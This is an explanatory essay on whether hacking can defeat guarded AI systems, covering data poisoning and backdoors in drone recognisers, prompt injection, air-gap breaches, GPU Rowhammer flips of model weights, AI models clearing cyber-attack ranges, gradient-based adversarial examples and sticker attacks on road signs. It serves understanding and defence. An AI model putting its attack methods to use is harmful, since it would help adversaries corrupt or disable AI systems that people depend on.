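# Can hacking defeat an advanced AI system, even behind military-grade security?

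## What would it mean to defeat an AI system by hacking it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system here means software whose behaviour comes mostly from data. For example, programmers write a procedure that uses thousands of labelled pictures to learn the difference between a tank and a tractor, rather than writing the rules themselves. The procedure produces a model, which then sorts new pictures.

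An attacker can try to defeat an advanced AI system in two broad ways. The first is an ordinary break-in, in which the attacker gets onto the computers that hold the model and copies, alters or deletes it. The second is to exploit how the model learns and reacts by giving it material made to mislead it, without breaking into the computers. Research on this second kind of attack is called adversarial machine learning. Researchers coined its terms piecemeal, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since collected them and tried to standardise them. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, AI 100-2 E2025), classifies these attacks and leaves ordinary break-ins to the older cybersecurity literature.

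People often claim that an attacker can always defeat an AI system by flooding it with data and disrupting its learning algorithm, whatever security protects it, including military-grade security. Testing that claim requires knowing what the system is doing when the data arrives and what would count as defeating it.

### Training, weights and inference

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. We can write it as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the full set of weights. For an image recogniser, x is the grid of pixel values in a picture, and the output is a list of scores, such as 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "lorry".

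Training sets the weights. In the commonest form, supervised learning, developers give the training program pictures that already carry the right label. A loss function, L, turns the gap between the model's scores and the right label into a single number, large when the model is badly wrong. The program then calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would make the loss smaller, and makes that change:

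w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The program repeats this step on successive batches of examples until the average loss stops falling. Developers then test the model on pictures that were not used in training and deploy it.

*Inference* is running a trained model on new inputs, normally without changing its weights. For example, an image classifier takes in pixels and outputs scores. Giving it a million misleading pictures would produce some wrong outputs but leave its weights unchanged.

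Training and use are not always cleanly separated. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system whose owners keep fine-tuning it (training it further) on data gathered while it operates, so an input it receives today may be part of its training data next month.

Large language models, the models behind chatbots, also have a training stage and an inference stage. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because earlier messages influence its later answers. They do so only while they remain in the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text or other input that it can take into account at once.

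### One example: an image recogniser on a drone

Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group. The software only has to pick out objects in the camera image and keep a lock on one of them. *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes Ukrainian drones for which a human chooses the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, so jamming the radio link no longer necessarily makes the drone crash. A National Guard programmer quoted in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press) calls this "task-level autonomy".

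Building the recogniser starts with collecting footage. The fullest account is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It rests largely on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, so its performance figures need some caution. The Defence Ministry's Avengers team started in 2022 with pictures from fixed roadside cameras, and switched to drone footage once the Russians had left the north and the road pictures were no longer much use. Volunteers and private firms helped label the material under common rules. Volunteers also search the messaging service Telegram for photographs of Russian vehicles.

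An attacker can reach an AI system as early as the collection of its training data. *Data poisoning* means corrupting the data from which a model learns, and an attacker can do it without breaking into anything, by posting a photograph that a volunteer may later collect. The attacker might want to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning or tampering, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular mark painted on a vehicle. In an older article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency warned that developers who do not track where each item of data came from may let malicious examples in.

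The next stage is training, which developers rarely start from scratch. Most of the Ukrainian guidance models began as free, open-source models, which developers retrained on classified combat footage using government computers. The footage stays on those computers, but the public model or a software library the developers use may already contain a fault when they download it. The Avengers team also keeps a separate validation set, with pictures of the same tank in other colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Testing on such a set catches accidental errors but could miss a backdoor, because the pictures may not contain the trigger that activates it.

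The finished model then goes onto a chip. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, packs a computer, a camera and a pretrained recogniser into a module about the size of a bar of soap. Developers encrypt the onboard software because drones come down behind enemy lines. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy the hardware in weeks but needs far longer to copy the software. An attacker could also get in through updates. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to gather recordings of a new weapon, and its engineers then update all the stations remotely. An intruder who took control of the update channel could send every station a bad model at once.

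In flight, the recogniser runs inference on whatever the camera sees, and the enemy controls part of that scene. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which fool people as well as software. An *adversarial example*, an input deliberately altered to make a trained model err, can be subtle enough that a person looking at the same picture notices nothing odd. CSIS describes drones that learn from each operation, but adds that the AI now in the field is limited to basic recognition and tracking. A decoy that fools a pretrained recogniser does not change its weights, though it may do further harm later if the footage is added to the training set under the wrong label.

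The last place to attack is stored memory. A drone's recogniser stores little beyond the position of the target it is tracking. Systems built on language models store much more, including documents, databases and notes from earlier tasks, all of which may enter the context window. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these systems' weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. This allows *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes.

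### What an attack can damage, and what the attacker knows

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by what they damage, and three of its categories are old ones in computer security.

An attacker can breach an AI system's secrecy by extracting the weights, training data or other confidential material, which NIST calls a privacy compromise. An attacker can also undermine its correctness by making the model give answers that suit the attacker, which NIST calls an integrity violation. The third target is availability, which is users' ability to get timely and reliable service. An *availability attack* aims to make the system useless or slow rather than steer it to a chosen output. The attacker may poison the training data so heavily that the model becomes useless, tamper with the weights, or send a running model inputs that take excessive time and energy to process.

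For generative AI, which produces text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse. Misuse means getting a model to do what its owner has forbidden. A chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions may otherwise be working perfectly well, even though its owner's restrictions have failed.

Some of the scheme's categories overlap. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning, direct tampering with a model, appears under three different identifiers. They prefer to sort attacks by technique, which gives eleven types. But the attacker's purpose is a better starting point for judging a claim about hacking, since one technique can serve several purposes.

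A claim about an attack also needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the weights. An enemy engineer who has decrypted the recogniser from a crashed drone is at least close to the white-box case. An enemy soldier who has only watched which vehicles the drones target is near the black-box end.

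Researchers study white-box attacks even where no real attacker would know so much, because they show how a system performs in the worst case. White-box attacks in the taxonomy include *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. What an attacker can change is separate from what they know. For instance, to plant a backdoor through poisoned data and then use it, an attacker must be able to alter the training data and later add the trigger to the live input.

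### Degrees of defeat

"Defeat" covers outcomes that differ enormously in what they cost the owner.

| Outcome | On the drone | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | The recogniser takes a tank for a lorry | Perhaps nothing; the next frame may come out right |
| A lasting fault | Every drone with this model ignores vehicles that carry a certain mark | Finding the fault, then retraining or replacing the model |
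| An outage | The recogniser freezes, or runs too slowly to steer by | A restart, or a clean copy of the model |
| Theft | The enemy has a copy of the weights | Nothing brings the secret back, though the original still works |
| Destruction | No working copy of the model remains | Rebuilding from the data, if the data survive |

A researcher who reports breaking a model has often produced the first of these many times in a laboratory. To stop a dangerous AI, hackers would need to cause a long outage at the very least, and probably destroy the system. Destroying it is hard because the weights are a file that can be backed up. For example, deleting the recogniser from one drone doesn't affect the copies on other drones.

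### What "military-grade" security means

The phrase sounds like a specification, but it names no single standard. In advertising it nearly always stands for AES-256, as BGR's *Here's What 'Military-Grade' Encryption Really Means* explains. The US government does use that encryption method for top-secret material, but so can anyone else, and the label does not mean that the US military has certified the product. Real military standards run into the thousands if one counts the cancelled ones, according to IEEE's *Military standards*, and plenty of them have nothing to do with intruders. MIL-STD-810 deals with environmental engineering and MIL-STD-461 with electromagnetic interference. (Graded security levels for guarding AI weights do exist, but they come from RAND, an American research institute.)

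What people usually have in mind is a bundle of measures:

- Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to try one by one. A computer normally has to decrypt a model before running it, so the protection is strongest while the file is in storage or in transit.
- Access control limits which people and programs may read a file, change it or run it.
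- Vetting checks the background of staff before they get that access.
- Classified networks carry secret material between approved machines and users, apart from the public internet.
- An *air gap* is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks. Staff have to carry data across by hand, on a disk for example.

Ukraine's drone programme has some form of encrypted software on the drone, controlled access to the military dataset, and vetted developers. How well such measures work depends on how they fit together. BGR makes this point about encryption, saying its strength depends on the entire system and not on the algorithm alone. Some openings are also part of the design. The drone's camera has to look at a battlefield that the enemy can rearrange, and a dataset that draws on Telegram takes in outside material before any safeguard can check it.

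### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the popular case that hacking can defeat any AI system, however well guarded, has four premises:

1. Attackers can get into every guarded system.
2. An attacker who floods an AI system with data disrupts its learning.
3. No defence is complete.
4. What beats one AI system beats the others.

The claim that an attacker can get in is about computers and the people who run them, and the argument depends only partly on it. CSET observes that because models have to learn from data, an attacker can succeed without any access to the network the model runs on.

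"Flooding" could mean either filling a training set with bad examples, which is data poisoning, or sending a running system more input than it can process, which is an availability attack and need not involve learning. The premise also assumes that the system is learning during the attack or will later learn from what the attacker sends.

The statement about defences could mean that every defence sometimes lets an attack through, or that a determined attacker can always get the result that matters. The conclusion follows only from the second, stronger claim. The last premise could likewise mean that a single attack works unchanged on many systems, or only that attackers can build a similar attack for each new target, given the access and labour required.

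## Does military-grade security keep intruders out?

Attackers have broken into some of the most closely guarded computers in the world, including machines with no connection to the internet. The first premise of the popular argument is that attackers can break into every guarded system, which is a stronger claim. Ordinary computer security is a good test of that claim because an AI model runs on the same kinds of machine as other software.

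### Crossing an air gap

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It targeted Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant where the computers controlling the centrifuges had no link to the internet. Journalists have traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

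The worm crossed the air gap on removable drives and engineers' laptops. Its makers infected several Iranian companies, some of which dealt in industrial control equipment, and relied on people to carry the infection into Natanz. One version exploited a Windows flaw unknown to Microsoft, so viewing the contents of an infected USB drive was enough to infect a computer. Accounts differ on how the first copy reached Natanz, and some involve a recruited engineer.

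Once inside, the worm searched for computers running the Siemens software that programs industrial controllers. If the attached equipment matched a particular layout of centrifuges, it changed their speed and replayed earlier, normal readings to the operators; otherwise it did no damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges. The operation was extremely expensive and used four previously unknown Windows flaws and detailed knowledge of the plant. It crossed an air gap and set enrichment back but did not stop it.

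A much cruder worm had already done something similar to the US military. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm, Agent.btz, spread through the unclassified and classified networks of US Central Command. It was a variant of a worm that antivirus companies already knew. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2010, William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the attack the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. The clean-up took more than a year, and the Pentagon banned removable drives for most of that time. It has not said publicly what, if anything, the intruders took.

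Both worms crossed air gaps because people still had to move files, and the owners of an air-gapped AI system would also have to move files to bring in software and training data.

### What the Pentagon's testers find

Two famous cases don't tell us how often attackers succeed. Tests are better evidence, and the US military publishes some of its results.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which friendly hackers attacked weapon systems under development. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the testers took control relatively easily and worked largely undetected. In one test, two people got in within an hour and had full control within a day. The testers often needed only simple tools because they found weak passwords and unencrypted communications. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities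 in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) gives part of GAO's explanation, that the Pentagon had focused for years on protecting its office networks and much less on protecting the weapons. GAO thought an entire generation of systems had probably been designed and built without adequate thought for cybersecurity.

In the same audit, GAO expected the known flaws to be a fraction of the total because the tests were limited in scope. But as Lygaas pointed out in a news report, the audit also described a weapon system that satisfactorily kept out remote users, the attackers people usually have in mind, although it did not keep out insiders.

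More recent results are mixed. The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed 12 systems in fiscal year 2025 for survivability, which covers missiles and bullets as well as hacking. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed. The 2025 pass rate was higher, at 50%, but with only 12 systems the rise could easily be chance.

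DOT&E also sponsors red teams, hackers who play the enemy, to attack working military networks during exercises. In 2025, the office observed that the teams were finding it harder to get in and stay in. It also said the teams needed more resources, so some of the difficulty may come from weak attackers rather than strong defences. Once in, a red team could use its access at one regional command to go after targets in another command's area.

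Attackers have other ways in besides the internet. In nine missions during the year, teams tried to physically enter secure military sites, and at several sites they found weaknesses that opened a path to the computer networks. In an earlier report, for fiscal year 2023, DOT&E reported that relatively simple radio attacks had caused critical disruptions to missions.

The Pentagon no longer plans on keeping everybody out. Its preferred design, called zero trust, requires every user and device to prove its identity at each step, on the assumption that an enemy is already inside the network. DOT&E wrote in its 2022 review that years of its own assessments had confirmed this assumption. The change is taking time. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) looked at 24 of the department's business computer programmes and found that four still had no plan for meeting the 2027 zero-trust deadline.

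Future test results may also reveal less. The office had between 237 and 266 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, but only 173 at the end of September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some removals were routine, for example because testing was complete. But the office also lost staff after a May 2025 order from the Secretary of Defense, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's view that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO was describing a risk and had no confirmed case of a faulty weapon getting past oversight.

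### "Has been breached" and "can be breached at will"

Attackers have breached many guarded systems, so nobody should assume that a system is impenetrable. But this record does not show that attackers can enter any system whenever they choose. Security works mostly by making attacks more expensive, slower and more likely to be discovered.

Discovery matters more than people tend to think. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. If being caught ends the campaign, the attacker's chance of getting in first is

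p / (p + q)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attacker is never caught, a patient attacker is certain to get in eventually. If each attempt also has a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out, the chance of ever getting in falls to about one in eleven. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores that attackers learn from failure and defenders repair holes. But the popular argument that a patient attacker always gets in depends on the attacker never being caught and on attempts taking no resources. The most worrying part of GAO's 2018 findings may therefore be that the testers went largely unnoticed.

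How useful a break-in is depends on the intruder's goal. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, but a saboteur has to reach every copy before the owner notices and starts disconnecting systems.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to say how much security an AI system needs to stop each kind of attacker. It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably keep from stealing the model's weights.

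| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
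| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The sums are rough, but they make the first premise easier to judge. "Hackers can get in" is true of an SL2 system if the hackers are a criminal syndicate, but probably false if they are two students working for a weekend. The scale also measures protection against theft, so a laboratory could reach SL5 and still run a model that misreads altered pictures.

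Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct ways for attackers to reach the weights. They include bribing staff and entering buildings as well as exploiting software, so better encryption alone would not move a laboratory far up the scale.

The top level requires measures that companies do not normally take. The weights would stay on completely isolated networks, where very few people could access them. Special hardware would let users send the model questions and get answers without being able to read out the weights. The owners would also put a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A model that fills one terabyte takes about 12 days to copy through a link that carries one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. An intruder could be inside the whole time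 and still be noticed before the copy finished. Nevo and colleagues expected this level to take years of development and help from governments.

AI laboratories do not say publicly how close they are to the top security level, SL5, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced stricter protections against criminal groups and other non-state attackers. The protections were not meant to cover states that single the company out, which suggests a target of roughly SL3. Detailed specifications for SL5 are very new. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, starts to turn RAND's description of that level into requirements for data centres. Even this standard aims only for a system that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority state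 operation, which is not a guarantee.

Even if the weights were secure, intruders could still steal the techniques and design know-how behind the model. A later RAND report deals with this knowledge, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories and is therefore much harder to protect than a file. Its theft would help a rival build its own model but would not stop the owner's model.

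### Attacking the machine beneath the model

An intruder who can run programs on the right machine may be able to change the weights through the machine's physical memory, even without permission to edit them.

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit, a 1 or a 0, as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the machine renews it many times a second. Reading one row over and over can make a cell in a neighbouring row lose enough charge between two renewals to change its value. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in the memory of ordinary processors for more than a decade. Attacks on the separate memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, are much more recent.

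Which bit flips makes an enormous difference. Models often store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign (s), five for the exponent (e) and ten for the fraction (m). The ordinary values follow the formula

w = (−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005, too small a difference to notice, but flipping the first bit of the exponent turns 01110 into 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 32,768. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. One weight that is 65,536 times too large can outweigh everything else in the sum, leaving later layers to work from a meaningless number. Most weights are small, so most have a 0 in that first exponent position and are vulnerable to the same flip.

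*GPUHammer* (2025), by a team at the University of Toronto, showed that this works on an NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The team produced only a few bit flips, but a single well-placed flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. This would cause an outage until the owner reloaded the weights.

NVIDIA responded by recommending that users turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores a few extra check bits beside the data. On these cards, one byte of check bits probably covers every 16 bytes of data. ECC can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect, but not repair, two. Three or more can cause a false repair, leaving wrong data that the machine treats as correct. Because flips were so rare, two in the same group seemed very unlikely, and ECC looked like a good solution.

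It lasted about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), from the same university, reported a far more intense way of disturbing the memory. With ECC off, they counted between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. The flips included 387 pairs and two triples that fell within the same 16 bytes, too many for ECC to correct.

They then switched ECC on for the A6000 and caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops everything running on the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud service. Lin and colleagues also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine even with ECC on. An intruder with full control could read or replace the model, which is much more useful to them than damaging one weight.

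To use these attacks, the attacker must already be able to run programs on the GPU, for example as another customer of a cloud service that shares it. Outsiders can't do this on a military system that runs on its own machines, so Rowhammer would help someone who had already got in to do more damage. The four cards are also workstation models with a type of memory called GDDR6. The largest AI data centres mostly use GPUs with a different type, and *GPUThor* does not show that the attack works on those. Still, hardware defences can become outdated. ECC stopped the known attacks until someone worked out a stronger one, and owners of the affected cards then had to look for another defence.

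### How AI changes the attacker's costs

RAND's scale measures attackers by their people, time and money. AI models that can hack could reduce how much of each an attack requires. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring how well these models hack.

One AISI measure of AI hacking ability is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports a February estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. The November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. The measure has become less reliable at the top of its range, because only six tasks take experts eight hours or more and the new models solve nearly all of them.

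The harder test is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to take over step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

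A few years ago, an attack like this would have taken a skilled person days. Now anyone with access to the model can start ten attempts and wait. Attackers therefore also need that access, and companies can restrict who uses their strongest models. Such restrictions may only delay attackers. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months. It has since found a smaller gap, but that comparison covers progress only up to February 2026, so it leaves out the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

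Defenders can use the same models to look for their own weak points, and some have told AISI that recent models are significantly better at finding them. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders fix what they find. The military is likely to fare badly if its weapons are like one in GAO's 2018 audit, whose programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment.

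However, the ranges are very different from a guarded military network. They are small, and the model starts with access to the network, so it skips the step that an air gap is meant to prevent. They also have no security staff or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In the earlier formula, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that the defenders catch it. AISI has good evidence that AI is raising p, but almost none about q. A program that tries thousands of things quickly might be very easy to spot, or it might learn to avoid detection. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges to find out.

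## How can an ordinary-looking input make a model fail?

An attacker can also make an AI system fail without breaking into any computer, by controlling an input that the system has to accept. For example, the drone's camera has to photograph whatever is on the battlefield, so the enemy can paint a lorry in a way that causes the system to fail.

Encryption doesn't help, because it only protects the picture of the painted lorry on its way to the recogniser. An air gap doesn't help either, because light still has to reach the lens. In the usual layout of an AI system, as Kiribuchi and colleagues describe it, sensors, human users and outside systems all feed the model while it operates. Closing these channels would make most systems useless.

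The owner could add a filter that rejects hostile pictures. But the filter would also have to recognise which pictures are hostile, so an attacker could try to fool it too.

A system's exposure depends on who controls its inputs. Outsiders can do very little to influence a model that only reads temperature sensors inside a locked plant, but an enemy can control much of what appears in front of a battlefield camera.

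### Calculating a misleading picture

Random changes to a picture rarely fool a good image classifier. In the standard attacks, the attacker calculates which change will do the most damage, using nearly the same mathematics as training. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss, whereas training changes the weights to reduce it.

Suppose the picture x has n pixels. For each pixel i, the attacker calculates gᵢ, the rate at which the loss L rises as that pixel gets brighter. Together these numbers form the gradient ∇L, taken here with respect to the picture rather than the weights. If the attacker changes each pixel by a small amount δᵢ, the new loss is approximately

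L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

To keep the change hard to see, the attacker sets a limit, ε, on how much any one pixel may change. Each pixel has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose the best change for each separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to brighten the pixel by the full ε, and if gᵢ is negative, to darken it by ε. This gives

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

where sign turns each positive number into +1 and each negative number into −1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because it needs the gradient only once.

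A simple model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose a recogniser multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds the results and labels the picture "tank" if the total is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels (100 × 100), and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. An unaltered picture of a tank scores +1.5.

The attacker sets ε = 0.01, darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is tiny. But there are 10,000 of them, and they all push the same way:

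10,000 × 0.0002 = 2

The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, and the recogniser no longer labels the picture "tank". Ordinary digital pictures have 256 brightness levels, so no pixel has changed by more than about three levels, and a person would probably see the same tank.

Random noise of the same strength would barely move the score. If each pixel went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The calculated change moves it a hundred times as far. A model's performance on noisy pictures is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an attacker.

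Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of normal digits and 99% of altered ones. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These tests used ε = 0.25, a change that is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. For photographs, a much smaller change could be enough. The team changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

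### Taking many small steps

The fast gradient sign method relies on an approximation, because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the original picture. In a complicated model, the gradient may point in a different direction a short distance away, so one large step may not make the model fail.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one:

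xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the size of a step, and Π is the projection, which puts back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. For example, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.002, a pixel that started at 0.500 can drift to 0.510 over five steps. If the next step takes it to 0.512, the projection returns it to 0.510. (Despite the name, the attacker is climbing towards a higher loss.)

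The attacker can also repeat the process from different random starting points within the limit, in case one run gets stuck. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports an experiment with 100,000 starting points around a single example. Projected gradient descent has since become the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

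Both methods need the gradient, and computing it normally requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by sending the model many inputs, or can build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target, which is called *transfer*.

### Why are models so sensitive?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear sum explained them in deep networks too. Designers build these networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because that makes them easier to train. Thousands of tiny changes could then add up just as they do in the tank example. The success of an attack that takes so little computation is some evidence for this explanation.

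But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict the near-linearity account. Many networks are made of linear pieces, with one straight-line rule in a small region of possible inputs and a different rule in the next region. Under that account, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones. The networks were also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum still explains how a simple linear model fails, but it is at best an incomplete explanation for deep networks.

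In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the right label, even one that people wouldn't notice. For instance, if a faint texture is common in pictures of cats, a model can use it as readily as ears or a tail.

Their definitions make this precise. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

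E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E means the average over all pictures. The feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change, δ, to each picture:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The researchers call a useful feature non-robust if it fails the second condition. Such a feature helps the model on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can also use it to mislead the model.

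To check that non-robust features carry real information, the team started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a wrong class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary model chose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection seemed mislabelled to a person.

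They then trained a new model on this collection alone and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a model trained normally and about 10% for guessing. A model can learn what cats look like from such data more or less only through the tiny alterations. In a harsher version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs were labeled as cats, for example. The visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new model still got 43.7% right.

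This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, but as Ilyas and colleagues noted, it does not show that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use non-robust features and seem to be weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general. It argues that if they were as good as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

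The disagreement affects whether retraining is a useful defence. If the weakness is specific to one set of weights, training the model again may move it to different inputs. If it comes from patterns in the data, a new model trained on the same data will probably have the same weakness.

### Road signs

An attacker using a sticker can't control every pixel of the image, as they could by altering the image file. The camera will capture the sticker from changing distances and angles, in different light, and the printer may not reproduce the colours exactly. Physical attacks therefore usually make a large change to a small area, with a pattern designed to work across many views.

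Road signs became the favourite test. From 2017 onwards, researchers showed that printed posters or stickers could make an image-recognition model miss a stop sign or detect a sign that wasn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions. Such results received a lot of press coverage, but most of the research tested academic models rather than the systems in cars on sale.

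In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They chose three published methods for hiding signs and built each attack using two publicly available recognisers, since they had no access to the cars' software. They printed the attacks, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, and drove past at 5 mph. Not every car could read both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations, and they tried each three times.

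The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, whose speed-limit function resisted every attack. The overall *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack reaches its goal, was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks tested on models other than the ones they were built on.

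One likely reason is that many of the cars remember signs. The researchers showed a car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, because one correct detection makes the attack fail.

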